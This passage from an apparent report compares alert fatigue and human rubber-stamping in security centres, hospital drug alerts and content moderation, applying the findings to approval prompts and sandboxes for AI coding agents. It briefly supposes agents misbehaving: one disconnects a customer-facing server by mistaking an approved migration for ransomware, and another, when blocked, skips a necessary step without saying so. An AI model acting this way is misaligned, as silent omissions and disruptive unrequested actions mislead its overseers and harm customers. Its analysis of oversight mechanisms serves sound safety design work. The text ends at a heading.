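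Some of this may be poor writing under time pressure. Moosmann and colleagues marked strictly, and an analyst can recognise a familiar pattern without being able to describe it. But such recognition is least reliable when the pattern is new, and colleagues can't check it. Many analysts complained of missing information that was available in the logs or the centre's database of devices. More experienced or confident analysts didn't reliably give better explanations.

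In both real cases, security software had already blocked the connection or quarantined the file. Moosmann and colleagues quote one analyst's explanation, "action was prevented, it is OK", as an example of weak reasoning. The analyst's view of the immediate danger is reasonable, but somebody still has to find out how the malware got there.

There is less direct evidence of alert fatigue than the amount of discussion suggests. In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 core studies of software that filters, ranks, combines or explains alerts. Their definition of alert fatigue includes a fall in accuracy over a shift, but the evidence they cite for that fall is analysts' impressions and practitioners' reports. They also say that analysts cope by suppressing whole classes of alerts or skimming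 by severity, which can leave blind spots for attackers to exploit.

Software can shrink the queue. DeepCASE, one system in the survey, has analysts label groups of similar event sequences instead of individual events, which cut their workload by about 90% in its evaluation. But only a small part of the research was done in working security centres, and Ndichu and colleagues conclude that the evidence doesn't yet support fully autonomous decisions in critical security work.

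In simulations from *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026), language models that screened alerts removed about 90% of the false ones, but they also closed every alert for 31% to 44% of the attacks that earlier stages had detected. Canale then limited the models' authority with fixed rules that sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts. Under those rules, Google's Gemini 4 missed none of the 25 attacks left for it to screen in the first three simulated environments, and 4 of 23 in three new ones.

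### Isolating a device before anyone investigates

In 2013 attackers installed malware on the network of the American retailer Target to steal customers' card details. A detection tool raised an alarm, and analysts in Bangalore passed it to a team in Minneapolis, which took no action. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had switched that feature off. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, switching off automatic responses is not unusual, because most security centres don't trust their alarms enough to risk disrupting the business.

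The supercomputing centre used both automatic blocking and human review during the November 2021 break-in. The first alert came at 3:44 a.m., after the attacker had got into a server. The automatic system blocked the attacker's scan of other machines inside the network. But the server stayed connected until an analyst cut it off at 7:11, and in the meantime the attacker used it to try thousands of passwords on outside machines.

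About 39% of the alerts the automatic system handled were benign triggers, such as scans by outside security companies, so its error rate was high by that measure. Temporarily blocking a scanner does little harm, but isolating a server can do a lot. *SecODD* (2026), a framework for deciding when automated cyber defence may act, gives a hypothetical example in which an agent mistakes bulk file renaming for ransomware during an approved migration. It disconnects the server, which takes down a service that customers are using. One suggested remedy is to require two independent signs of ransomware before isolating anything.

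Zou, Gong and Towsley (2003), in *Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis under Dynamic Quarantine Defense*, proposed acting on weaker evidence and restricting less. They were concerned with worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, sometimes faster than people can respond. Under their scheme, a suspicious machine goes into quarantine at once, but where possible the quarantine blocks only the network port that is behaving oddly. It ends automatically after a fixed time *T*, even if nobody has inspected the machine. If a machine outside quarantine sets off alarms at an average rate λ, the share of time it spends in quarantine is roughly

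λ*T* / (1 + λ*T*).

Suppose the quarantine time *T* is 10 minutes. An infected machine that sets off an alarm after an average of 10 minutes outside quarantine spends half its time in quarantine. A healthy machine with one false alarm every 1,000 minutes spends about 1% of its time there. Extending the quarantine to an hour raises these shares to about 86% and 6%. Because a false alarm now quarantines only one port for a few minutes, the security team can make the detector more sensitive and catch infections earlier. Axelsson needed very few false alarms because each one took up some of a person's attention, but most false alarms here can be handled without a person.

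Zou and colleagues calculated that such a quarantine would slow a worm, giving people more time to respond, and would make a large outbreak less likely. They used mathematics and simulation and did not test the quarantine on a working network.

Blocking one port is much like running an agent's action with limited authority, since the machine keeps working with less network access and a person can look at it later. Disconnecting the whole machine is more like refusing the action. Both restrictions start only after a detector has noticed something, when the attacker may already have done some damage. A sandbox is in place before a command runs, whether or not anyone suspects it.

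Automatic release transfers less well to agents than the rest of the scheme does. A machine that is still infected when its quarantine ends will probably set off another alarm and be quarantined again, after a few more minutes to spread the worm. But nobody can recall an agent's email once a timer has released it from the drafts folder.

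## Why do clinicians override most drug alerts?

When a doctor orders a drug on a hospital computer, clinical decision support software checks the order against the patient's record and a database of risks, such as allergies, excessive doses and pairs of drugs that interact badly. If it finds a match, it usually raises an interruptive alert, a message that holds up the order until the doctor responds. According to *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts*, the message describes the interaction and the possible harm, and often recommends monitoring the patient, changing the dose or stopping a drug. The doctor can accept the alert by changing the order, or override it and continue with the order.

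Override rates for drug alerts range from 49% to 96% in a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues, cited in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017). Some newer figures are higher. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* (2026) reports that clinicians overrode 98% of 850,672 medication alerts in 2023. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) reports that they overrode 98.9% of 101,492 drug allergy alerts in the same year. The rate for allergy alerts barely varied with severity, at 98.5% for life-threatening reactions and 98.9% for milder ones.

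### When an override is correct

An override shows only that the doctor kept the order, and there are often good reasons to keep it. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018), a review of allergy alerts, lists the usual ones: the patient has tolerated the drug before, monitoring is enough, the benefit outweighs the risk, or the alert doesn't matter clinically. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (2025), most alerts were correct in content, but many were irrelevant to the patient, much like the benign triggers security analysts see. In *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* (2022), only one interaction alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. In the rest, the doctor was already dealing with the risk or the alert wasn't relevant.

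Doctors can be right about most overrides and still miss most of the alerts that matter. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* reports that doctors in intensive care override about 90% of alerts, and that 84% of those overrides seem appropriate. If both figures describe the same alerts, then out of every 100, doctors accept 10, correctly override about 76 and wrongly override about 14. Even if all 10 acceptances were right, doctors acted on only about 41% of the alerts that deserved it (10 of about 24).

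It is much less clear how often a wrong override harms a patient. Légat and colleagues found only one study that reported outcomes for allergy alerts, and in that study overrides seldom led to harm.

Hospitals also keep useless alerts because administrators and clinicians judge them differently. In interviews for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026), administrators considered an alert successful if it worked as designed and helped the hospital comply with regulations or respond to a safety incident, while clinicians wanted it to change treatment. An alert can therefore keep meeting the administrators' standard even if every clinician overrides it.

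### Overload or desensitization

Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations for overrides, both of which people often call alert fatigue. One is cognitive overload, in which clinicians doing complicated work get so many uninformative alerts that they can't pick out the useful ones. The other is desensitization, in which they stop responding to a particular alert because they have seen it so often. Removing uninformative alerts would address overload, but desensitization would require retiring old alerts or changing how they look.

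The data covered 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, who received 1.27 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts between January 2010 and June 2013. The reminders recommended care such as vaccines or diabetes tests, and usually appeared when a clinician opened a patient's record. Clinicians accepted about a fifth of the reminders and under 1% of the drug alerts. The clearest results concern reminders, because the acceptance rate for drug alerts had little room to fall further.

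The median clinician in the study got 3.2 reminders per visit, and each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% drop in the likelihood of accepting a reminder. If a clinician accepted 25% of reminders at an average of three per visit, a 30% drop for each added reminder would take this to 17.5% at four per visit and about 12% at five. The number accepted per visit would fall from 0.75 to 0.70 and then to 0.61, so the clinician would get more reminders but accept fewer in total.

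Clinicians were also less likely to accept reminders when more of them were repeats, meaning the same reminder to the same clinician about the same patient within a year. Acceptance fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of repeats. About a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts were repeats. After a first override, clinicians overrode 88% of repeated reminders and 99.9% of repeated drug alerts.

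These are comparisons between clinicians, so they can't establish that extra or repeated reminders caused the lower acceptance. Low acceptance could also be partly responsible for the repeats, because an ignored reminder may well come back at the next visit and count as one. The number of patients and visits per year had no detectable effect, but annual totals are a crude measure of workload because they reflect little of how rushed a clinician was at a particular time.

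The evidence against desensitization is thinner because only six reminders were both new during the study and common enough to follow over time. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for just one of them, a flu vaccine reminder for patients over 65, probably because more patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere as the season went on. But Ancker and colleagues also cite a 2012 trial by Embi and Leonard in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

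A later study, *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* (Cha, Jung and colleagues, 2020), also found a change over time. It followed 993 doctors and 2.7 million alerts at a Seoul hospital for 18 months. The alerts appeared as a line of text under the order and didn't interrupt anyone, and the override rate was comparatively low at 61.9%. The rate started climbing more steeply after about a year, and averaged 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve. The rise could reflect desensitization, but overload fits the data just as well, because the number of alerts rose at about the same time and doctors who received more alerts showed larger increases in their override rates.

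Clinicians seem more likely to accept alerts that tell them something new. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers warnings that a patient's genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Clinicians accepted 60% to 66% of these alerts every year from 2020 to 2024, with no sign of a decline. There were only 2,361 alerts in those five years, too few for many clinicians to have grown tired of them. Clinicians accepted 40% of the alerts when the patient had taken this type of painkiller before and, by subtraction, about 96% when the patient had not. *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care* (2009) found the same pattern for drug interactions, where the odds of accepting an alert were only 3% as high if the patient had already received the drug.

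On balance, the evidence supports overload from uninformative alerts better than desensitization as the reason clinicians override them. However, the two explanations are hard to separate when the most frequent alerts also tend to be the least informative.

### Removing alerts and ranking them

Clinicians at one urban medical center became only slightly more responsive to medication alerts after it removed weaker ones, a change that should help if overload is the main problem. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares the five months before and after the center stopped showing alerts for drug interactions of intermediate severity. The share of orders that triggered any medication alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%, and acceptance rose from 5.3% to 7.4%.

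Even this modest rise doesn't prove that clinicians paid more attention, because removing the alerts they were least likely to accept would raise the average even if their attention hadn't changed. The number of accepted alerts seems to have fallen, from roughly 3,300 to 2,900, and some of the lost 400 may have been useful warnings.

Results from intensive care are more encouraging. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* describes a trial with 9,887 patients in which doctors received alerts only for interactions that mattered in intensive care. Patients received 12% to 14% fewer high-risk drug combinations and spent less time in intensive care, and staff properly monitored more of the risky combinations that remained. However, four of the nine units had not used interaction alerts before, so the trial partly measured the benefit of introducing good alerts as well as removing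 bad ones.

Another approach is to keep the alerts but make the serious ones harder to dismiss. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared 71,350 alerts at two academic medical centers that used the same interaction-checking service. Only one center displayed alerts differently according to severity. Clinicians there complied with 29% of alerts, compared with 10% at the other center. For the most severe alerts, the rates were 100% and 34%.

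The tiered site's 100% compliance came from a hard stop on those alerts, meaning that the software refused the order. The moderately severe alerts offer a fairer comparison, because clinicians at both sites could override them. Compliance with these was 29% at the tiered site and 10% at the other. A slide on the study, *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, attributes this gap to less alert fatigue, as the tiered site had fewer interruptive alerts. That may explain part of the gap, but probably not all 19 percentage points, since removing over a third of alerts elsewhere produced a gain of only about two. The hospitals may also have differed in ways unrelated to tiers.

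A more recent hospital study found an even larger difference between alert levels. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026), the system intercepted 96.9% of the inappropriate prescriptions it flagged at the mandatory level, 54.2% at the warning level and 1% at the reminder level. Each level covered different kinds of error, so how the alerts were displayed can't explain the whole difference.

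### A block that delayed treatment

Hard stops are tempting because they work even when nobody is paying attention. Strom and colleagues tested one in a randomised trial that began in August 2006 at two Philadelphia hospitals. The hard stop targeted the combination of warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which makes bleeding much more likely in patients on warfarin. Penn Medicine, the hospitals' parent organisation, quotes Strom as calling this one of very few interactions "that have been shown to matter".

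*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes how the block worked. A clinician who ordered one drug for a patient already taking the other got a message that the software couldn't process the order. To proceed, the clinician had to phone the pharmacy or state that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. In the control group, a pharmacist phoned the clinician about the risk, as was already the hospital's practice.

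The trial randomized nearly 2,000 clinicians, but only 100 of them ordered the combination. After 57% of the 194 blocks, the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, compared with 13.5% of the 148 equivalent orders in the control group. The ten-minute limit may understate the effect of the phone calls, since a pharmacist might well have called later. The block became steadily less effective after its first three months, which is another hint that clinicians become desensitized, even to an alert they cannot simply click away.

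The hospitals' ethics board stopped the trial after about six months because four patients in the blocked group got drugs they needed late or not at all. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, never got it as a preventive treatment. The other two waited one day and three days for warfarin. Reviewers checked the records and found no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. Before the trial, the same board had objected that it would be unethical to deny the control group the block because it was so obviously effective.

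Trouble for four of the 52 patients whose orders triggered the block is a high rate for a safety measure. But the trial didn't establish how many bleeds the block prevented, so it is unclear whether the block did more good than harm. Strom and Schinnar say that counting the prevented bleeds would require reviewing the records of patients who received both drugs.

Alerts other than hard stops can also have such side effects. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025), a review of 69 studies, mentions a rise in surgical infections after one hospital introduced an alert to shorten courses of preventive antibiotics. However, most of the reviewed studies that measured patient outcomes found a benefit.

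### Safer defaults

A hospital can also change what happens when the doctor does nothing. Clinicians tend to choose the option that is listed first or already ticked. *Addressing ‘hard‐to‐fund’ research questions in bowel research* (2026) reports this tendency and proposes randomising which option that is, to compare treatments.

*Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults* (2026) describes a record system that stopped filling in 20 tablets by default on prescriptions for an opioid painkiller. Prescribers then had to enter a number themselves, but they didn't have to read a warning. The average prescription shrank by 15%, which amounted to about 3,200 fewer tablets over four months. The change had no significant effect on surgical residents, though, and fewer tablets are a benefit only if patients still had enough pain relief.

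Gentler changes have a mixed record. *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness* (2026) examines a randomised trial of six tools for diabetes care in older adults, including a drug list with the recommended options at the top. A pilot had improved adherence to the guideline by about five percentage points, but the full trial found no effect. In a January 2026 trial by Lauffenburger and colleagues at a single academic center, covered by Consultant360, behaviourally designed electronic health record tools led doctors to withdraw more potentially inappropriate drugs from older patients. The most effective version increased the share of patients who had a drug withdrawn, from about 27% to 37%.

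Switching a tool off can also show whether clinicians still need it. HealthDay's *Effect of Behavioral Intervention on Reducing Care Overuse in Seniors Not Sustained* (2025) reports on a randomised trial at 60 Chicago practices that tracked results for 12 months after the prompts ended. The reduction in unnecessary urine tests lasted, but the reduction in prostate cancer screening of older men did not. Clinicians apparently still needed the prompts to limit screening, though they no longer needed them for urine tests.

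### What carries over to agents

A clinician who overrides an alert is keeping an order they wrote themselves, usually for a patient they know something about. A person reviewing an agent's command didn't write it and may not know why the agent proposed it. The reviewer should therefore be less attached to the command, but is also less likely to approve it based on information the software lacks. So high override rates in medicine don't directly show whether developers approve commands carelessly or for good reasons.

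Hospital pharmacists are a closer match because they check other people's orders. In *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (2022), prescribers overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions. Pharmacists reviewed some of these overrides and recommended a change in 3.2% of the ones they reviewed. Prescribers accepted 79.2% of those recommendations, so about one review in 40 changed a prescription. This low rate, like the approval rate in Claude Code, doesn't by itself show how careful the checks were. One pair of blood thinners caused half of the alerts, and a better rule for that pair would save prescribers and pharmacists more work than greater diligence would.

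The findings on repetition probably apply best to AI agents. A developer who has approved the same test command five times learns nothing from a sixth prompt. The software could reuse the earlier approval if it kept the scope equally narrow, such as the same command in the same folder for the rest of the task. Allowing the command with any arguments would go too far, like switching off every warfarin alert because a doctor once overrode one.

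Ranking by severity works less well for agent actions. Pharmacologists can list dangerous drug pairs in advance, though about 300 patients a year at the Philadelphia hospitals still receive both of Strom's drugs, sometimes for good reason. The danger of deleting a folder, however, depends on what is in it. Blocking all deletions would cause the same problem as in the trial, and an agent might respond by skipping a necessary step without saying so.

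Medicine also has few ways to carry out a doubtful order in a limited form. Nobody can test a drug combination on a copy of the patient, so hospitals mostly choose between warning the doctor, blocking the order and calling the pharmacist. The opioid default is the closest to a restriction, because it changed what was prescribed when the prescriber made no choice, but still let them ask for more. Keeping a coding agent's network access off until someone turns it on works in much the same way.

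## When does human review turn into rubber-stamping?

Content moderation means deciding which posts an online platform should remove, hide or leave up. *Inside content moderation*, by Stenzel, Mosene and Efferenn, describes the usual arrangement, in which algorithms categorise posts and deal with some automatically, while human moderators get the unclear or sensitive ones. This is meant to give people more time for difficult decisions, but the cases they are left with are often the most complex and distressing. Many moderators are also outsourced workers in precarious jobs. An agent that escalated only its uncertain actions would leave its reviewer with a similar queue.

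### Nineteen seconds per post

Commercial moderators in India routinely get about 1,500 items to review in an eight-hour shift, according to the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025). That leaves 19.2 seconds per item without breaks. The figure of 1,500 comes from *To let content be or not be* (Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas, 2025), which draws on interviews with 16 moderators. *Hard labour conditions of online moderators* (2025), by the same researchers, adds that moderators must be at least 95% accurate, which allows up to 75 errors per shift.

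Moderators coped by starting with the items they could judge quickly, which left the complicated ones waiting. On one moderator's platform, removing a post took two steps and de-ranking it (showing it to fewer people) took four. She skipped items flagged for de-ranking, such as impersonations, so they often stayed up until another moderator dealt with them. On some platforms, the extra steps instead made moderators more likely to remove a post than to de-rank it.

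Another moderator's supervisor told her to make sure that none of the words highlighted by the software remained on a profile, so she deleted them without considering the context. It seems a little unfair to call this carelessness, since she was following instructions. Sixteen interviews can't show how common any of this is, but they show how a process can formally include a human check while the software makes the decision.

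### What volunteer moderators look at

Volunteers do most of the moderation in Reddit's discussion communities. Their queue collects posts and comments that users report, that Reddit's spam filters catch, or that match a community's rules for a tool called AutoModerator. *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (Bajpai and Chandrasekharan, 2025) surveyed 110 of these moderators about how they use the queue.

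One respondent said the queue usually held fewer than 150 items and took under ten minutes to clear. A queue of 150 would get about four seconds per item, much less than in India, even though there was no productivity target. So speed alone is weak evidence of rubber-stamping. Obvious spam may need only a glance, and moderators tended to work straight through the queue when their community's reports were few or easy to judge.

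Others were more selective about what they reviewed. Some started with reports from people, or with whatever looked most urgent or severe. The respondent who supplied the title's comparison treated reports as smoke alarms and looked for clusters, which probably meant a bigger fire. Although Reddit had added panels showing some of the context, most moderators still regularly left the queue to read the surrounding conversation or look up a user's history, which a moderator with 19 seconds can rarely do.

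Moderators often disagree with each other and with their software. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.3 million moderation actions over five years in 24 Reddit communities. In about one case in seven, at least two moderators, human or automated, took conflicting actions. These disputes were relatively common over trolling, where a user's intent is hard to read. When two people disagreed, the one who reversed the decision had been a moderator for 51 days longer on average, a small difference given that Bajpai and Chandrasekharan's respondents averaged five years.

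In 87% of disputed sequences, a bot acted first and a person acted last, and 93% of those involved a person approving something the bot had just removed. The exact shares are uncertain because Alipour and colleagues also attribute more than half of the disputed actions to cases without any bot, which is hard to reconcile with the 87%. Still, these moderators clearly didn't accept every automated removal. We don't know how many wrong removals they let stand, since a case counts as disputed only if somebody reverses an action. The communities had also chosen to publish their logs, and most were political or controversial, so they may have had more disputes than usual.

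### Experiments with wrong recommendations

Experimenters can give people deliberately wrong or biased recommendations and count how often people follow them. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) did this for hiring with 528 online participants. For each job, participants had four minutes to pick three of five candidates. Two qualified candidates were white, two other qualified candidates were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, and the fifth candidate had a résumé for a different job.

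Without AI recommendations, participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When a simulated AI recommended only the white candidates for a high-status job, participants favoured white candidates in about 90% of their selections. When it recommended only the non-white candidates, they favoured those candidates in about 91%. In some conditions, the recommendations swayed even participants who rated them as poor.

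Simple inattention doesn't explain this well, because Wilson and colleagues excluded the 15% of trials in which participants picked the unqualified candidate. The four remaining candidates were about equally good, so following the AI wasn't an obvious mistake in any single case. The bias would show up only across many decisions, and each participant saw just one set of recommendations this lopsided. A person who approves an agent's actions one at a time would have the same difficulty noticing an error that shows up only across many actions.

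On a task with right and wrong answers, radiologists did much worse when they were given wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These figures don't give an exact acceptance rate, because some of the wrong ratings may not have matched the wrong suggestion.

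Wrong AI advice can also be worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals who were much less accurate with wrong AI advice than without AI, although correct advice helped them a great deal.

How often people catch an error depends heavily on what they need to know to recognise it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong place in the table. They caught only 31% of errors that required them to apply the task's rules, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen.

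Some studies have found much less deference. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public followed incorrect AI advice in 9% of trials, and cadets at the US Military Academy did so in 3.9%. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four had experts doing tasks that fitted their work. Five of the nine that found it had recruited online workers who had no stake in the task and often earn more by finishing quickly.

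That suggests much of the bias comes from weak incentives, though Dratsch's radiologists are an exception. Their task was close to their ordinary work, although they did it in an experiment rather than a clinic. These results vary too much for any single acceptance rate to be a sensible forecast for people reviewing agents. Beck's comparison is probably more useful, because the same people, doing the same task, went from catching most errors to missing most of them once spotting the errors required some understanding of the rules.

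### Explanations, incentives and time

Having the AI explain its recommendations doesn't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong advice, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. This is plausible, since a fluent argument can make a wrong answer more convincing. Explanations aimed at a particular problem may do better. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports a benefit from explanations about fairness in an experiment on parole decisions. But it measures automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI, which has the same weakness as an approval rate.

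There is less evidence on accountability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, as well as with the task and the interface. Beck and colleagues tested a financial incentive instead, offering half of their participants a £0.75 bonus if they finished in the most accurate 10%, but it made no meaningful difference. The bonus may have been too small or seemed out of reach, or participants may already have been doing their best at a task they found hard.

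Participants did reject fewer figures when rejecting took more work. Beck and colleagues required half of them to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one. This half let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse. The extra errors would still outweigh the fewer false alarms in a queue where a missed error does far more harm. Approval prompts for agents also make rejecting more work than approving when the reviewer has to explain what the agent should do instead.

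Extra time seems to help, but the evidence is correlational. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compares lists of candidates on a real recruitment platform and finds that recruiters' lists were fairer by gender than the AI's, and fairer still when recruiters deliberated more. In Beck's experiment, time and accuracy were uncorrelated in the raw data. After adjustment for participants' characteristics, slower participants caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. Neither study assigned people to work slowly or quickly, so the slower ones may simply have been more careful.

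Beck and colleagues also found that participants with a lower opinion of AI caught more errors. Choosing sceptical reviewers might therefore help more than paying a bonus, as long as they don't reject so many good actions that people stop sending them actions to review.

### What a shorter queue can fix

Reviewers may approve actions without examining them because they have too little time, lack the information to judge, defer to the machine, or have no power or incentive to refuse. These causes often occur together, but sending reviewers fewer actions addresses some more than others.

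Sending reviewers fewer items helps most directly by giving them more time for each one. Suppose a proper check of a post takes two minutes. A moderator could then do 240 checks in an eight-hour shift, so the Indian moderators' queue of 1,500 would have to shrink by 84% for every post to get a proper check. Halving the queue would give them only 38 seconds per post. If software removed the easiest posts first, the remaining ones would also take longer to check than the old average. An employer can cancel the whole gain by cutting staff or raising targets.

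Whether a shorter queue helps reviewers who lack information depends on whether they can look it up. A Reddit moderator with fewer posts to review can open more conversations and look up more users. But Chatterjee and colleagues found that moderation tools often detach a post from the conversation around it, and more time with the same isolated post may not help much. Not knowing the rules is a separate problem that a lighter workload may not solve. Beck's participants had only ten tables to check and still missed most of the errors that depended on the rules.

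Reviewers can still defer to the software when the queue is very short, as they did with the 50 mammograms. Shortening the queue could even increase deference if the software became so reliable that reviewers almost never saw it fail. The evidence on this is mixed, because Beck and colleagues found no effect from making the first three suggestions all correct or all wrong. But a shorter queue with a larger share of real problems would counter the tendency to miss problems when they are rare.

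A shorter queue doesn't help a reviewer who isn't free to refuse. One freelance moderator in the Indian study received a group message saying that anyone who couldn't complete the targets "may leave". Chatterjee and colleagues recommend more secure jobs and less strict targets. They also recommend a cheaper change, making each enforcement action take the same number of steps so that moderators don't choose one just because it is quicker. For agents, the equivalent would be a prompt that lets the reviewer refuse, narrow or approve an action with one click each.

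Running routine agent actions in a sandbox can give a reviewer more time for the remaining requests, but those requests still have to be understandable, and the reviewer has to be able to say no without being punished for the delay.

### What people contribute to review

People are often better than automated systems at judging context, though it can take a second, more expert review to reach the right answer. In May 2023 a news outlet posted a video on Facebook in which a Pakistani politician called in parliament for the "hanging" of public officials, including himself. Automated systems at Meta, which owns Facebook, flagged it 45 times as possible incitement to violence. One human reviewer found a violation and another did not. Specialists then considered the political context of the speech and left the video up, and Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's hardest cases, agreed.

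Reducing human review has also caused problems. During the COVID-19 pandemic, platforms had fewer moderators at work and relied more on automation. Wrongful removals of content and appeals increased, according to the European Commission's impact assessment for the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms.

Human review also lets people contest a decision. The Digital Services Act requires large and medium-sized platforms to handle complaints about moderation under the supervision of qualified staff, and not solely by automated means. Reviewing a complaint is easier than approving a stream of requests, because the person complaining has already picked out the case and has a motive to explain what went wrong. This gives the reviewer more information and a better chance of finding an error. But the review comes after the decision, so it is little use if an agent has already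 deleted the data.

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that requiring human review so that a named person answers for a serious decision can backfire. Green surveyed 41 policies and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, which the evidence generally doesn't support. Such policies create a false sense of security by making a faulty algorithm look acceptable, and they let agencies and vendors blame its mistakes on the person who was supposed to catch them.

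Green proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and approve that case before the agency went ahead.

Results from experts doing their own work suggest that Green's view of what people can do is somewhat too pessimistic as a general rule. But Green's demand for evidence seems right, and it would apply equally to a company that relies on approval prompts. The company could plant known errors in the queue, as Anthropic did, and publish its reviewers' catch rate and false-alarm rate. It makes little sense to hold a reviewer responsible when they have 19 seconds per decision and no power to slow down.

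### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many systems for hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement. Whether a system counts as high-risk depends mainly on its purpose, so a coding agent doesn't qualify just because it can delete files.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies that build high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

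These provisions address information, deference and the power to refuse. They are weakest on time, because neither article sets a maximum workload or a minimum time per decision. The duty on automation bias may also achieve little. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that the Act gives no explicit guidance on how to make overseers aware of the bias, and warns that companies may just notify them that it exists. A notice seems unlikely to be enough, because Wilson's participants could recognise that the recommendations were poor and still follow them. The paper also warns that companies might instead design systems that push overseers to reject too much.

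None of these duties applies yet. They were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems in August 2026, but *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to August 2028 for the others. The amendment did not change the oversight requirements for stand-alone systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

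### Showing a post to fewer people while it waits

Platforms can reduce a doubtful post's distribution until someone has reviewed it, for instance by ranking it lower in people's feeds, rather than taking it down or leaving it up as normal. Reddit's AutoModerator filter is stricter and hides a post from the community until a moderator releases it, so a harmless post stays hidden if nobody gets to the queue.

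Suppose a post gets 1,000 views an hour and waits ten hours for review. Cutting its distribution by 80% reduces the views in that time from 10,000 to 2,000. If the post breaks the rules, the platform has prevented 8,000 harmful views. If it doesn't, the author has lost 8,000 legitimate ones. Let *q* be the share of flagged posts that break the rules, *h* the harm done by one view of a bad post, and *v* the value of one view of a good post. Reducing distribution does more good than harm if

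*q* × *h* > (1 − *q*) × *v*.

If one flagged post in ten breaks the rules, restricting how often flagged posts are shown is worthwhile only if the harm from a view of a bad post is more than nine times the benefit from a view of a good one. That may be true of incitement to violence but probably not of mild rudeness. The restriction also gives reviewers more time, because a post shown at a fifth of the normal rate takes 50 hours instead of ten to reach 10,000 views.

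There is little direct evidence of how well this works. In one well-known case that went badly, Facebook temporarily demoted a *New York Post* story about Joe Biden's family in October 2020 while it waited for fact-checkers. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told a US House committee in an August 2024 letter that the company shouldn't have demoted the story and no longer demoted posts in the United States while waiting for fact-checkers. A news story gets much of its audience in the first few days, so restoring its distribution later doesn't win back the readers it missed.

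A more ordinary problem, suggested by the Indian moderators' experience, is that reviewers may not use a middle option if it takes more work than the alternatives. Those moderators had to look at a post before deciding to de-rank it. To limit a post before anyone has looked at it, a platform has to let the software apply the restriction when it flags the post. The moderator then only has to lift the restriction or remove the post.

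## How can an agent's reach be limited while it keeps working?

An operating system controls which files a program can open and which connections it can make, so it can limit an agent's command from the moment the command starts, even if no one has reviewed it. Anthropic's Claude Code includes a sandbox that does this for shell commands on macOS and Linux, but the user has to turn it on.

### One command in a sandbox

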